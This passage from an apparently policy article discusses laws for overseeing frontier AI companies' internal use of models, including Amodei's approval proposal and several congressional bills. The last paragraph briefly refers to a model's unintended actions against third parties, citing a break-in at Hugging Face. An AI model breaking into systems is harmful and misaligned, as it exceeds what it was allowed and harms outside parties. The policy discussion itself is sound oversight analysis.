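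Much of what outsiders need to check a company's decision is less sensitive than the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. After a 90-day delay, a company could publish the dates when staff first used each major model, when someone approved that use, and when the last safety assessment took place. Competitors would learn little from these dates after that delay.

### Proposals for approval in law

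Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a law that goes beyond reporting. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began using a frontier model internally, and the government could block that use. Amodei would combine this law with embedded evaluators and the legal waiting period before a company can use a model in its research.

A company that follows a weak framework still complies with SB 53. Amodei's proposal would let an official who found the company's assessment inadequate stop the model before the company used it to develop a successor. The official could also stop models that the company never intends to release, which a ban on sales wouldn't affect.

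A government power to block internal use of a model is of little value if officials first learn of that use from a quarterly summary. The law would need to require notice before internal use begins, and to say which later changes require a new notice. Otherwise a company could get one model cleared, then improve it in small steps or give it wider permissions without notifying the government again.

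The regulator's workload seems manageable if the rule covers only major models. If four companies each started using a new one every 30 days, the regulator would have about 49 cases a year. A team that spends 20 working days on each case can handle about 12 a year, so the regulator would need four teams. If every checkpoint counted, it would need many more, and companies could reasonably complain about delay. Officials could limit the delay by letting companies start using a model after a fixed period unless the regulator objects, but an understaffed regulator would then approve models by default before it had finished reviewing them.

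Independence is harder to achieve. Government officials don't profit from a company's research, but they may want a national lead over other countries or want the model for themselves. A legal right to block use also doesn't give the government the expertise to judge a test of covert ability, so it would probably have to rely on the same small group of outside evaluators that companies use now.

Members of Congress have made three major proposals, but none had become law by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

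Whether officials could stop internal use depends largely on when their power to block a model applies. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Officials could block the release, but by then staff may already have spent weeks or months using the model to build the next one. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so an official who wanted to stop internal use would have none against which to judge the company's assessment. A definition in AIREA excludes internal use from enforcement, which applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody.

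The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to addressing the problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see how staff use models before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would probably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, even if the developer never sold the model involved. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months, and at the pace of 2026 a company could start using several more generations of models in that time.
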